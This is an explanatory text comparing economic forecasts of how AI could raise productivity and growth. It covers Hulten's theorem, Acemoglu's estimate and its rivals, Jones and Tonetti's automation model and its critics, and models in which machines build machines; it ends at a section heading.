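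*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on AI and growth into three schools, according to how broadly each expects AI to replace human labour. The sceptical school and much of the moderate one add up task savings in this way. Some official forecasts are close to those of the sceptical school. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, expects AI to raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

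### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding up the savings is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the notation of Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, it is

growth of TFP = sum over all producers of λᵢ × (growth of producer i's productivity)

where λᵢ is producer i's sales divided by GDP. Suppose a supermarket chain has sales worth 4% of GDP and becomes 1% more productive. It can sell the same goods with 1% fewer inputs, which frees inputs worth 0.04% of GDP for use elsewhere, so TFP rises by 0.04%.

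Hulten's theorem shows that in an efficient economy, the overall gain from a small improvement doesn't depend on how the rest of the economy adjusts. The last worker or machine in each firm already earns as much there as it could anywhere else, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to output. To calculate the gain, an economist therefore needs only the producer's share and the size of the improvement, not the elasticities that mattered so much in the previous section.

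### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to tasks instead of firms:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Each part is the product of two estimates. The share of tasks affected is the share that AI could help with, multiplied by the fraction of those where using it would be profitable. The cost saving is the percentage saved on labour, multiplied by labour's share of the cost of those tasks, because finishing work sooner doesn't reduce the firm's other costs.

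The inputs come from separate studies:

- Eloundou and colleagues rated thousands of work tasks by how far a language model could do them or speed them up. From their ratings, Acemoglu calculated that exposed tasks make up 19.9% of GDP.
- Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and found that US firms would profit from automating 23% of the exposed tasks.
- Two experiments with language models found gains of 14% for customer service agents and 40% for professional writers, an average of 27%.
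- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

The first two numbers imply that AI affects 4.6% of the economy within ten years, and the last two imply that it cuts costs there by 14.4%. Multiplying these results gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP rises somewhat more, because higher productivity leads to more investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so an addition of this size would be very hard to detect.

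### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into this formula and got about ten times the gain. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
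| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 |

Most of the gap comes from the first two rows, which concern how much of the economy AI affects. If the two papers used different figures only for labour cost savings, their results would differ by half.

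Aghion and Bunel make a good argument about the second row. The 23% reflects what automation cost when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that if costs fell at that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years, and that if costs fell by 50% a year, about 80% would be. These estimates are for computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom systems, so they may be a poor guide to language models that an office worker can open in a browser.

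The 60% on the first row is harder to defend. It comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities each occupation requires, while studies that rated individual tasks found less than 20%. An accountant needs good written comprehension, and AI has it, but that doesn't mean AI can do most of an accountant's work. Aghion and Bunel treat the choice as uncertain and report a range, from 0.07 points a year with the lowest values they consider reasonable to 1.24 with the highest.

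They also made an estimate from history. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8% a year before the First World War and 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when computers and the internet spread after 1995. If AI raises growth by as much as either, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. These figures measure labour productivity, not TFP. With α at one-third, TFP growth of 0.68 points supports about 1.0 point of growth in output per worker, so the two methods agree better than they first appear to. But the historical method assumes that AI resembles the most successful technologies of the past century, and that those technologies caused all of the acceleration that happened while they spread.

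The faster growth ended in both earlier cases. Making tasks cheaper raises the level of productivity once, much as a higher saving rate raises the level of income in the Solow model. Growth slows again when firms have finished adopting the technology.

### Exposure and adoption

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection, shows that the exposure figure depends heavily on how the ratings are read. It uses the same ratings as Acemoglu but finds that 40% of GDP is exposed, twice as much. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks by how much of each AI could do: none, less than 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% or all. For convenience, they also scored these groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and left out the whole 50–90% group. Including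 it would double Acemoglu's result without changing any assumptions about AI.

Arnon keeps the 23% figure at first, assumes that labour savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and adds a timetable for adoption. Earlier workplace technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing reached 40–50% of workers about ten years after their mass-market launch, and generative AI has started slightly faster. On this timetable, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then falls to less than 0.04. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

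The OECD's economists produced larger estimates. Their first, in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), put the gain for the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. It used a multi-sector model that allows for links between industries and changes in demand. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the work to other countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They assume a 30% gain in each affected task and exposure of 50–80% in knowledge-intensive services, against 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. They count only firms that use AI in their core business, and expect 30% to 60% of American firms to do so by 2034. The low figure is based on the historical spread of electricity and the high one on that of mobile phones.

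The estimated gain in annual labour productivity growth is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the most exposed industries and are expected to adopt AI more slowly.

Part of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from an accounting choice. In their OECD paper, Filippucci and colleagues count the whole 30% as a gain in TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk. Acemoglu's method would multiply the 30% by labour's share of the cost, which reduces it to 16%. Their choice is reasonable for an office that can take on more work with the same space and equipment, but less so for one where the freed desks sit idle.

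### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The experiments behind these estimates covered a few occupations and early models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to measure savings across many more tasks. Its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without its help. Claude's estimates put the average task at about 90 minutes without help and implied a time saving of about 80%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* reported that, extended to the whole economy, this would raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, and TFP growth by about 1.1 points.

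That TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, a ratio *AI Economics* (2026) also gives. Larger task savings explain only part of the gap, because changing only Acemoglu's 27% to 80% gives just 0.2 points a year. Anthropic's calculation also doesn't model adoption, and raising Acemoglu's 23% to 100% as well gives 0.85 points, most of the way to Anthropic's figure. The 1.8 points are therefore best read as what late-2025 models could contribute if the whole economy learned to use them within ten years.

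Even on that reading, the figure was probably too high for those models. Anthropic acknowledged that its estimates left out the time people spend on a task after the conversation ends, for example to check the answer. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. The company later roughly halved the estimate to allow for failures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses used Claude through its programming interface, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours. Neither estimate allows for better models, which would raise those success rates.

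The next table compares the assumptions behind the estimates. Some are for TFP and others are for labour productivity, which rises about one and a half times as much as TFP for the same improvement.

| Estimate | AI capability | Adoption | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Language models of 2023 | 23% of exposed tasks in ten years | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | Broad match with human abilities; computing gets cheaper | 50% of exposed tasks | 0.68 (TFP) |
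| Penn Wharton | 2023 exposure ratings; savings rise from 25% to 40% | 23% of exposed tasks at first, at the pace of earlier digital tools | 0.15 on average to 2035 (TFP) |
| OECD, for the US and Britain | Language models of 2023, with added software in the faster scenarios | 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |
| Anthropic, first estimate | Claude models of late 2025, with no later improvement | Full use; no allowance for slow adoption | 1.8 (labour productivity) |

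### When the changes are too large for the formula

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes but can fail for large ones. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate this by comparing Walmart with electricity generation, which each have sales equal to about 4% of US GDP. The theorem implies that losing a given fraction of either would do the same damage, even though people could shop elsewhere and most of the economy would stop without electricity.

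They derive the next term of the approximation. In the simplest case, where tasks combine directly into output and nobody can move between them, it gives

log Y ≈ s a + ½ s (1−s) (1 − 1/σ) a²

where log Y is measured from its starting level, s is the share of GDP that the affected tasks make up, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain in them. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is zero when σ is 1, so the theorem is exact for a Cobb-Douglas economy, however large the change. When σ is below 1, the second term is negative, which makes bad shocks worse and good ones less valuable. Baqaee and Farhi found that including it nearly tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

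The correction lowers Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain only slightly, from 0.66% to 0.62% when σ is 0.5. A critic who thinks the estimate is far too small therefore has to dispute its inputs.

For larger changes the formula becomes unreliable. Suppose AI raises productivity in tasks that make up a third of GDP, and workers stay where they are. The last three columns give the exact increase in output for different values of σ:

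| Productivity in the affected tasks | Cost saving | Formula: share × saving | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| 2 times | 50% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 10 times | 90% | 30% | 43% | 115% | 196% |

In the first row, the elasticity makes little difference and the formula is good enough. In the last row, the exact answers differ by a factor of more than four, and the formula gives less than any of them. The formula can also be too high, because with σ at 0.3 the gain cannot exceed the 19% ceiling calculated earlier. Anthropic's 80% time saving would correspond to a fivefold rise in productivity if the other costs of each task fell in proportion. For a rise that large, an economist cannot ignore the elasticity between tasks.

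The theorem also holds only if the economy is efficient. Where a few firms have market power, for example, sales shares no longer measure exactly what an improvement is worth. A small number of large companies control most of the data and computing power for AI, and Aghion and Bunel warn that this could keep out innovative new firms and make the gains smaller than their formula predicts.

### What ten years leave out

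Acemoglu's paper names four ways AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping workers with the tasks they keep, improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same list. Acemoglu's calculation covers only the first two. Arnon states similar limits for the Penn Wharton projection, which leaves out new products and tasks, changes in quality, and any effect of AI on innovation. The effect on innovation could matter most, because it would change the growth of A. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason.

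The effects of these omissions don't all go in the same direction. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) notes in a table that Acemoglu also considers new AI tasks with negative social value. More persuasive spam, for example, can add to measured GDP while making people worse off.

Defenders of the method reply that ten years is too short for the missing effects to become large. In a column titled *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu argued that most economic effects over the next decade "must involve existing technologies and improvements to them". The history of electrification gives this some support. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories with electric motors at first kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one turning shaft. Engineers could rearrange the factory floor only once each machine had its own motor, from the 1910s, and the productivity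 gains came about thirty years after the invention. Research also takes time to affect output. AI has suggested millions of possible new materials, but laboratories still have to test them.

The reply is more convincing about new industries and new science than about improvements in the models. AI can improve beyond its 2023 level within ten years, and Acemoglu's own sentence allows for this, but the inputs to his calculation leave it out. The models that Anthropic studied were only two years newer than those behind the exposure ratings, and their estimated time savings, though probably too high, were about three times the 27% in Acemoglu's formula. Software improvements can also reach existing users without new factories or machines.

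Slow adoption is the stronger reason to expect a small effect. Even with Anthropic's figures for time savings, the estimate rises to Aghion and Bunel's level only if firms apply AI to far more of the economy, and a better model alone doesn't make them do so. Slow adoption limits the effect less as time passes, and Acemoglu makes no claim beyond the decade. The same column calls it "basically impossible" to predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years.

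## The case that bottlenecks will keep the acceleration slow

Slow adoption matters less over several decades, since firms eventually adopt tools that pay for themselves. Some growth economists still expect only a gradual acceleration, because they think output will depend on whatever work machines cannot yet do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

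The remaining human tasks are weak links in the sense introduced earlier. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of Jones's essay, traces the idea partly to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development partly on that example. The blog, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, adds that some weak links have nothing to do with human labour. For example, AI cannot create land, and organisations take time to change.

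Jones does expect a large effect eventually. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He also considers it possible that electricity, antibiotics and semiconductors only kept growth from falling, and that AI will do the same for a while longer. According to the author note in the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the essay, and he became a paid employee on 30 June 2026.

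### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did when the piece was composed. Meanwhile, factories produce more per worker every year and pay higher wages. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching and nursing.

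The cost disease also slows growth. Suppose people divide their spending equally between two kinds of task. Productivity rises 5% a year in the first kind and not at all in the second, workers can move between them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Output growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 2.5%. The first kind of task keeps getting cheaper, but people don't buy proportionally more of it. Its share of spending falls to 34% after 20 years, 15% after 50 and 3% after 100, which lowers output growth to 1.7%, 0.8% and 0.2%. If σ were 1, the shares would never change and growth would stay at 2.5%.

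Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published in 2019. In a simple version of their model, machines do a fraction f of tasks and people do the rest:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = f (K/f)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)

The workforce L is spread over only 1−f of the tasks. Collecting the powers of 1−f in the last term shows that this has the same effect on output as a larger workforce:

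effective labour = L × (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

Automation raises effective labour because the same number of people work on fewer tasks, the ones that limit output. Let x be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If x is constant, effective labour per worker grows at x/(1−σ), which is 2% a year when σ is 0.5 and x is 1%. After 70 years, people would be doing half as many tasks, and effective labour per worker would still be growing at 2% a year.

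In Benjamin Jones and Liu's later model, capital's share of income can also stay steady, because cheaper machine work cancels the effect of automating more tasks once machines do most tasks and capital grows in line with output. A long history of automation is therefore compatible with Kaldor's facts.

Growth need not stay at 2%. In the model, the economists choose the value of x, and if AI doubled x, the growth of effective labour would also double. Whether bottlenecks keep growth slow depends on how large x has been and on what could change it.

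### How much of past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set out to measure past automation and simulate its future. They circulated drafts in January and March 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November.

The model has three sources of productivity growth. Machines get better at the tasks they do, people get better at theirs, and a general factor, which includes improvements in quality, raises output across all tasks. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

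When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost the same at first, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. How much of past growth came from automation therefore depends on whether those later improvements count. The narrowest definition, which counts only the switch, gives zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share at "around half".

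In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti write TFP growth as

growth of TFP = z + h + s × (m − h)

where z is the growth of general productivity, h and m are the yearly improvements of people and machines at their tasks, and s is capital's share of income. No statistical office publishes z, h or m, so they work backwards from x. Output per worker and the labour share imply that effective labour per worker in American private business grew 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. People crowding into fewer tasks explains at least x/(1−σ) of that, as in the earlier model. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, this comes to 2.4 points, which leaves about −0.1 for z and h together. Since TFP grew 1.2% a year, the faster improvement of machines has to supply the rest. With s at 0.35, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

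Human improvement can plausibly be put near zero because the official figures already count education separately. Jones and Tonetti say a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting matrices without a computer.

To make this calculation, Jones and Tonetti also have to assume that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking or seeing. On this view, work that people do slowly is expensive, because it takes a lot of labour, and also suits machines. If firms had mostly automated cheap tasks instead, crowding would explain less of the 2.3%, and z and h could be larger.

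### Dating automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes a report. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and to estimate the percentage of each task that machines performed in different decades. They then took a simple average across tasks to get f. By this measure, machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, and slightly fewer since 2000.

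This is the least reliable part of the work, and Jones and Tonetti called it the key "weak link" in their results in the January draft. The March estimates still had no margins of error. The instructions they published, for the motor industry, covered only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. That restriction suits a model with a fixed set of tasks but leaves out the new work for people that Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise.

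With these estimates, they asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of private-business TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The reason is again Baumol's cost disease. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, 42% in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvements in those machines would hardly have mattered. Freezing automation in 1987 instead would have eliminated 57% of TFP growth since then in motor manufacturing, and 50% in both retail and software. The exercise assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even though firms could not put them to new uses, which is hard to believe over 73 years.

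The private-business results under other assumptions are:

| Assumption | General and human improvement, points a year (at most) | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | No figure |

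A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. The main finding holds for all of these values of σ, but not if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. Machines' minimum lead over people then almost disappears, and the economists give no figure for lost growth. Halving the rate implies that machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 rather than 81%, and two careful historians could easily disagree by that much. Automation might still have been important, since the figures are lower bounds, but this method could no longer show it.

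### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output funds this research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research, in a loop they call a flywheel.

They simulate it at two speeds. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where they have outpaced people by 9.5 points a year. In both, they assume that human productivity at a given task rises 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection.

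Past data cannot show how automation will end, so each simulation has three cases:

| How automation ends | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
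| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls to 0.5% a year |

At the historical pace, the three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Capital's income share eventually reaches 100% in the first case and stays near its present level in the second. In the third it falls to zero, because machine work becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the last human tasks. No real economy could reach infinite income, so that mathematical result is best read as a sign that growth would be extremely fast by then.

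The third case still allows a lot of growth. If people end up with 3% of tasks, down from 19% in 2023, the whole workforce works on that 3%. The model then implies that output per worker levels off at about 18 times the 2023 figure, before counting any improvement in people.

The numbers have changed from one version to the next. The latest in this table come from Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*:

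| Version | Historical pace: income above its initial trend in 2040 | The same in 2060 | Computer-industry pace: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

At the historical pace, growth in the May figures rises slowly from 2.0% a year to 2.3%, then 2.6%, and reaches 3.0% later this century. After 40 years, people would be only 15% richer than if growth had never accelerated. At the computer-industry pace, they would be 3.2 times as rich as on the old trend by 2040 and more than 20 times as rich by 2050.

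The slides call the faster simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, but the American economy has not settled near that rate. The simulation's dates make more sense as years counted from whenever machines in general begin to improve the way computers have. On that reading, growth reaches 13% about two decades after the change begins.

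### What decides whether growth explodes

The two simulations differ because of the strength of the flywheel. Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending rises by 1% as well, which eventually adds λ/β percent to the stock of ideas, as in Jones's model of research. Those ideas improve machines and people, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti write the size of this second rise, as a multiple of the first, as

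Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s))

where θ_K is the percentage improvement in machines from 1% more ideas, θ_L is the same for people, and s is the level at which capital's share of income settles. The formula applies to the middle case, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth of income per person settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

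Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1, β to 3 and θ_L to 0.5, and s works out at about 0.36. At the historical pace, θ_K is 4.13, which makes Φ about 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, the long-run growth rate is 0.95%/0.05, or 19%. At the computer-industry pace, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

A Φ so close to 1 makes the long-run forecast very fragile, and the March draft has an approximation that shows how fragile:

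Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve and 3% is the initial growth of total output. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ is about 1.3 and growth eventually explodes even at the historical pace of automation. If σ is 0.1, Φ is 0.8 and growth settles at about 4% a year. If automation has been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, Φ is about 0.57 and growth settles at 1.3%, below today's rate. The middle case's long-run growth at the historical pace therefore depends heavily on σ and on the estimate of that pace.

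The forecast for the next few decades is much more robust. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the time until an explosion, 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth). With Φ at 1.3 and growth starting at 2% a year, the formula gives 167 years. At the computer-industry pace it gives 23 years, although the full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links have to be removed first. Much faster automation could bring explosive growth this century, but a higher σ alone would not.

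### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026) responded to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers the draft a very reasonable way to account for past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. He argues that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI.

One of his objections about research is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, whereas inventors have strong reasons to work on the current bottleneck. They do, but they had such reasons in the past too. If the automation rate is right, it already reflects 70 years of firms looking for ways to replace expensive labour, and the assumption that costly tasks are automated first partly captures this incentive. The objection is strongest if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at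 a particular bottleneck.

Because the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, it also leaves out AI systems that improve AI. Coey suggests that AI could change the research parameters by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which here means a higher λ or a lower β. At the historical pace of automation, cutting β from 3 to 2 raises Φ to about 1.4, which is enough for an eventual explosion. But the rough timing formula still puts that explosion more than a century away. To make a large difference by 2050, better research would have to come with faster automation or start a much quicker cycle of AI improving AI.

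Two more of Coey's suggestions concern labour. The first is to add digital workers, who can do the same tasks as people but whose numbers grow with investment. The model already lets capital completely replace labour in any task, so adding digital workers amounts to assuming that machines quickly become good at many new tasks. The second is to let AI make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that a better computer doesn't make a person any better at a task done purely by people. If AI tools raised output per person in the last human tasks by 3% a year, growth in the case where people keep 3% of tasks would fall to 3% a year instead of 0.5%. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than modelling them.

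The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, writing in July 2026 after a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario. The blogger attributes almost all of the disagreement to robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will do some jobs for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger thinks software that learns across many tasks has already removed the main obstacle to general-purpose robots, and so expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

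The post, which puts σ at 0.2 rather than the March draft's 0.3, also argues that σ stops mattering once machines do the weak-link tasks. That is true if machines take over every task, but the post accepts that people may still do dementia care and sport, and dismisses these as unnecessary for growth. In a model with σ below 1 they would matter, because people would spend a growing share of their income on them as everything else became cheap. With 3% of tasks left to people, output per worker levels off at about 18 times its 2023 level if σ is 0.3, and at about 70 times if σ is 0.5.

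Even the lower of those ceilings is high enough for the blogger's forecast, since ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by 14. A more immediate obstacle is building the machines. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. For capital to grow 30% a year, either annual output would have to rise from about 0.4 to 1.75 times the value of the capital stock, or people would have to invest a far larger share of output.

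Both critics object to forecasting AI from historical data. Jones and Tonetti's private-business figures end in 2023 and most of their industry figures end in 2017, so recent progress in AI barely appears in them. Their computer-industry simulation allows for a break with the past. It raises growth in 2040 from 2.3% to 13%, which is closer to the blogger's 30%, but its machines improve at the pace of an existing industry. A general-purpose robot that could learn most of the remaining jobs within a few years would automate work faster than anything in their data.

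That data supports each side a little. Automation slowed slightly across private business after 2000, despite the internet, but sped up substantially in software. Jones's example of a persistent weak link is the self-driving car. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and developing self-driving cars has taken more than 20 years since then.

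## The case that replacing labour with capital would multiply growth

Bottlenecks limit growth only while some necessary work still needs people. If machines could do all of that work, including building more machines, growth could become several times faster even if nobody automated research. Economists reach this result with the same models they use to explain slow growth, but drop the assumption that capital needs human labour.

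### Growth when machines build machines

With a saving rate of i and depreciation of d, as in the Solow model,

growth of K = i × (Y/K) − d

Diminishing returns normally make output per unit of capital, Y/K, fall until growth stops. In the robot model, diminishing returns disappear, so Y/K settles at a constant level and growth continues. Economists call this an AK model, after the production function Y = AK.

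How fast the economy grows depends on how cheap the machines are. The earlier robot example had α at one-third, with capital of $300,000 and output of $100,000 per worker. Here it also has the 24% saving rate and 5% depreciation from the Solow table. Technology and the human workforce are constant.

| Cost of robots to replace one worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
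| $300,000 | $0.18 | None |
| $100,000 | $0.37 | 3.8% a year |
| $30,000 | $0.82 | 14.6% a year |
| $15,000 | $1.30 | 26% a year |

At a cost of $300,000, robots are profitable, but people save too little to keep the stock of machines growing, and capital levels off at about 5.5 times its starting value. Growth lasts only if robots cost less than about $234,000.

If machines also improve, growth keeps rising. Halving the cost from $30,000 to $15,000 raises growth from 14.6% to 26%, and another halving would raise it again. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that this would not normally stop the acceleration, because better machines raise the return on saving. Saving could fall fast enough to stop it only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

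Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contains an early calculation of this kind, with no automated research and parameters meant to be conservative. In its model, the economy grows 4.3% a year before machines take over most jobs and around 40% a year afterwards, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

### What a digital worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated the cost of replacing a worker with software. By explosive growth they mean world output rising more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. With constant technology and a labour exponent of 0.7, they find that growth passes that threshold if

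cost per digital worker ≤ i^(10/7) × $150,000

They use an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at the time. At that price, the formula requires a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

The result is very sensitive to the cost of a digital worker. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save all their income. Chips that wear out at 30% a year would raise the required saving rate from 20% to 40%. The $15,000 estimate also excludes a robot body. An industrial welding system cost about $100,000, and adding that to every digital worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%.

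Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the cost of computation halves about every two and a half years. After ten years of such declines, even the pessimistic brain estimate would require a saving rate of only 14%. Robots have no comparable record of getting cheaper, so the argument is much stronger for office work than for building or nursing. If only office work is automated, the bottlenecks described in the previous section would still limit growth.

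### Where the income goes

The labour share falls towards zero because income from machines grows with their number, while the human workforce stays about the same size. In the example, at $30,000 per worker-equivalent, the labour share drops to 9% once firms have built the robots, and to less than 1% after another 20 years of growth.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a lot of money. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing workers, wages end up where they started once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group. In the earlier CES example, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (ε) is 2, the thousandfold increase in capital that cuts the labour share to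 6% also multiplies the wage by 11.

Wages can still fall if robots get cheaper quickly, because owners then move capital out of the equipment that people use and into robots. In the robot model, the wage falls whenever robot productivity grows more than 1/α times as fast as A. If α is one-third and A grows 1% a year, robots that improve by more than 3% a year lower wages. In the example, the human wage falls from $66,667 to about $24,600 at a robot cost of $30,000. Hanson describes a similar sequence, in which machines first raise wages by making workers more productive and later push wages down as fast as computer prices fall.

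### Land, energy and other fixed resources

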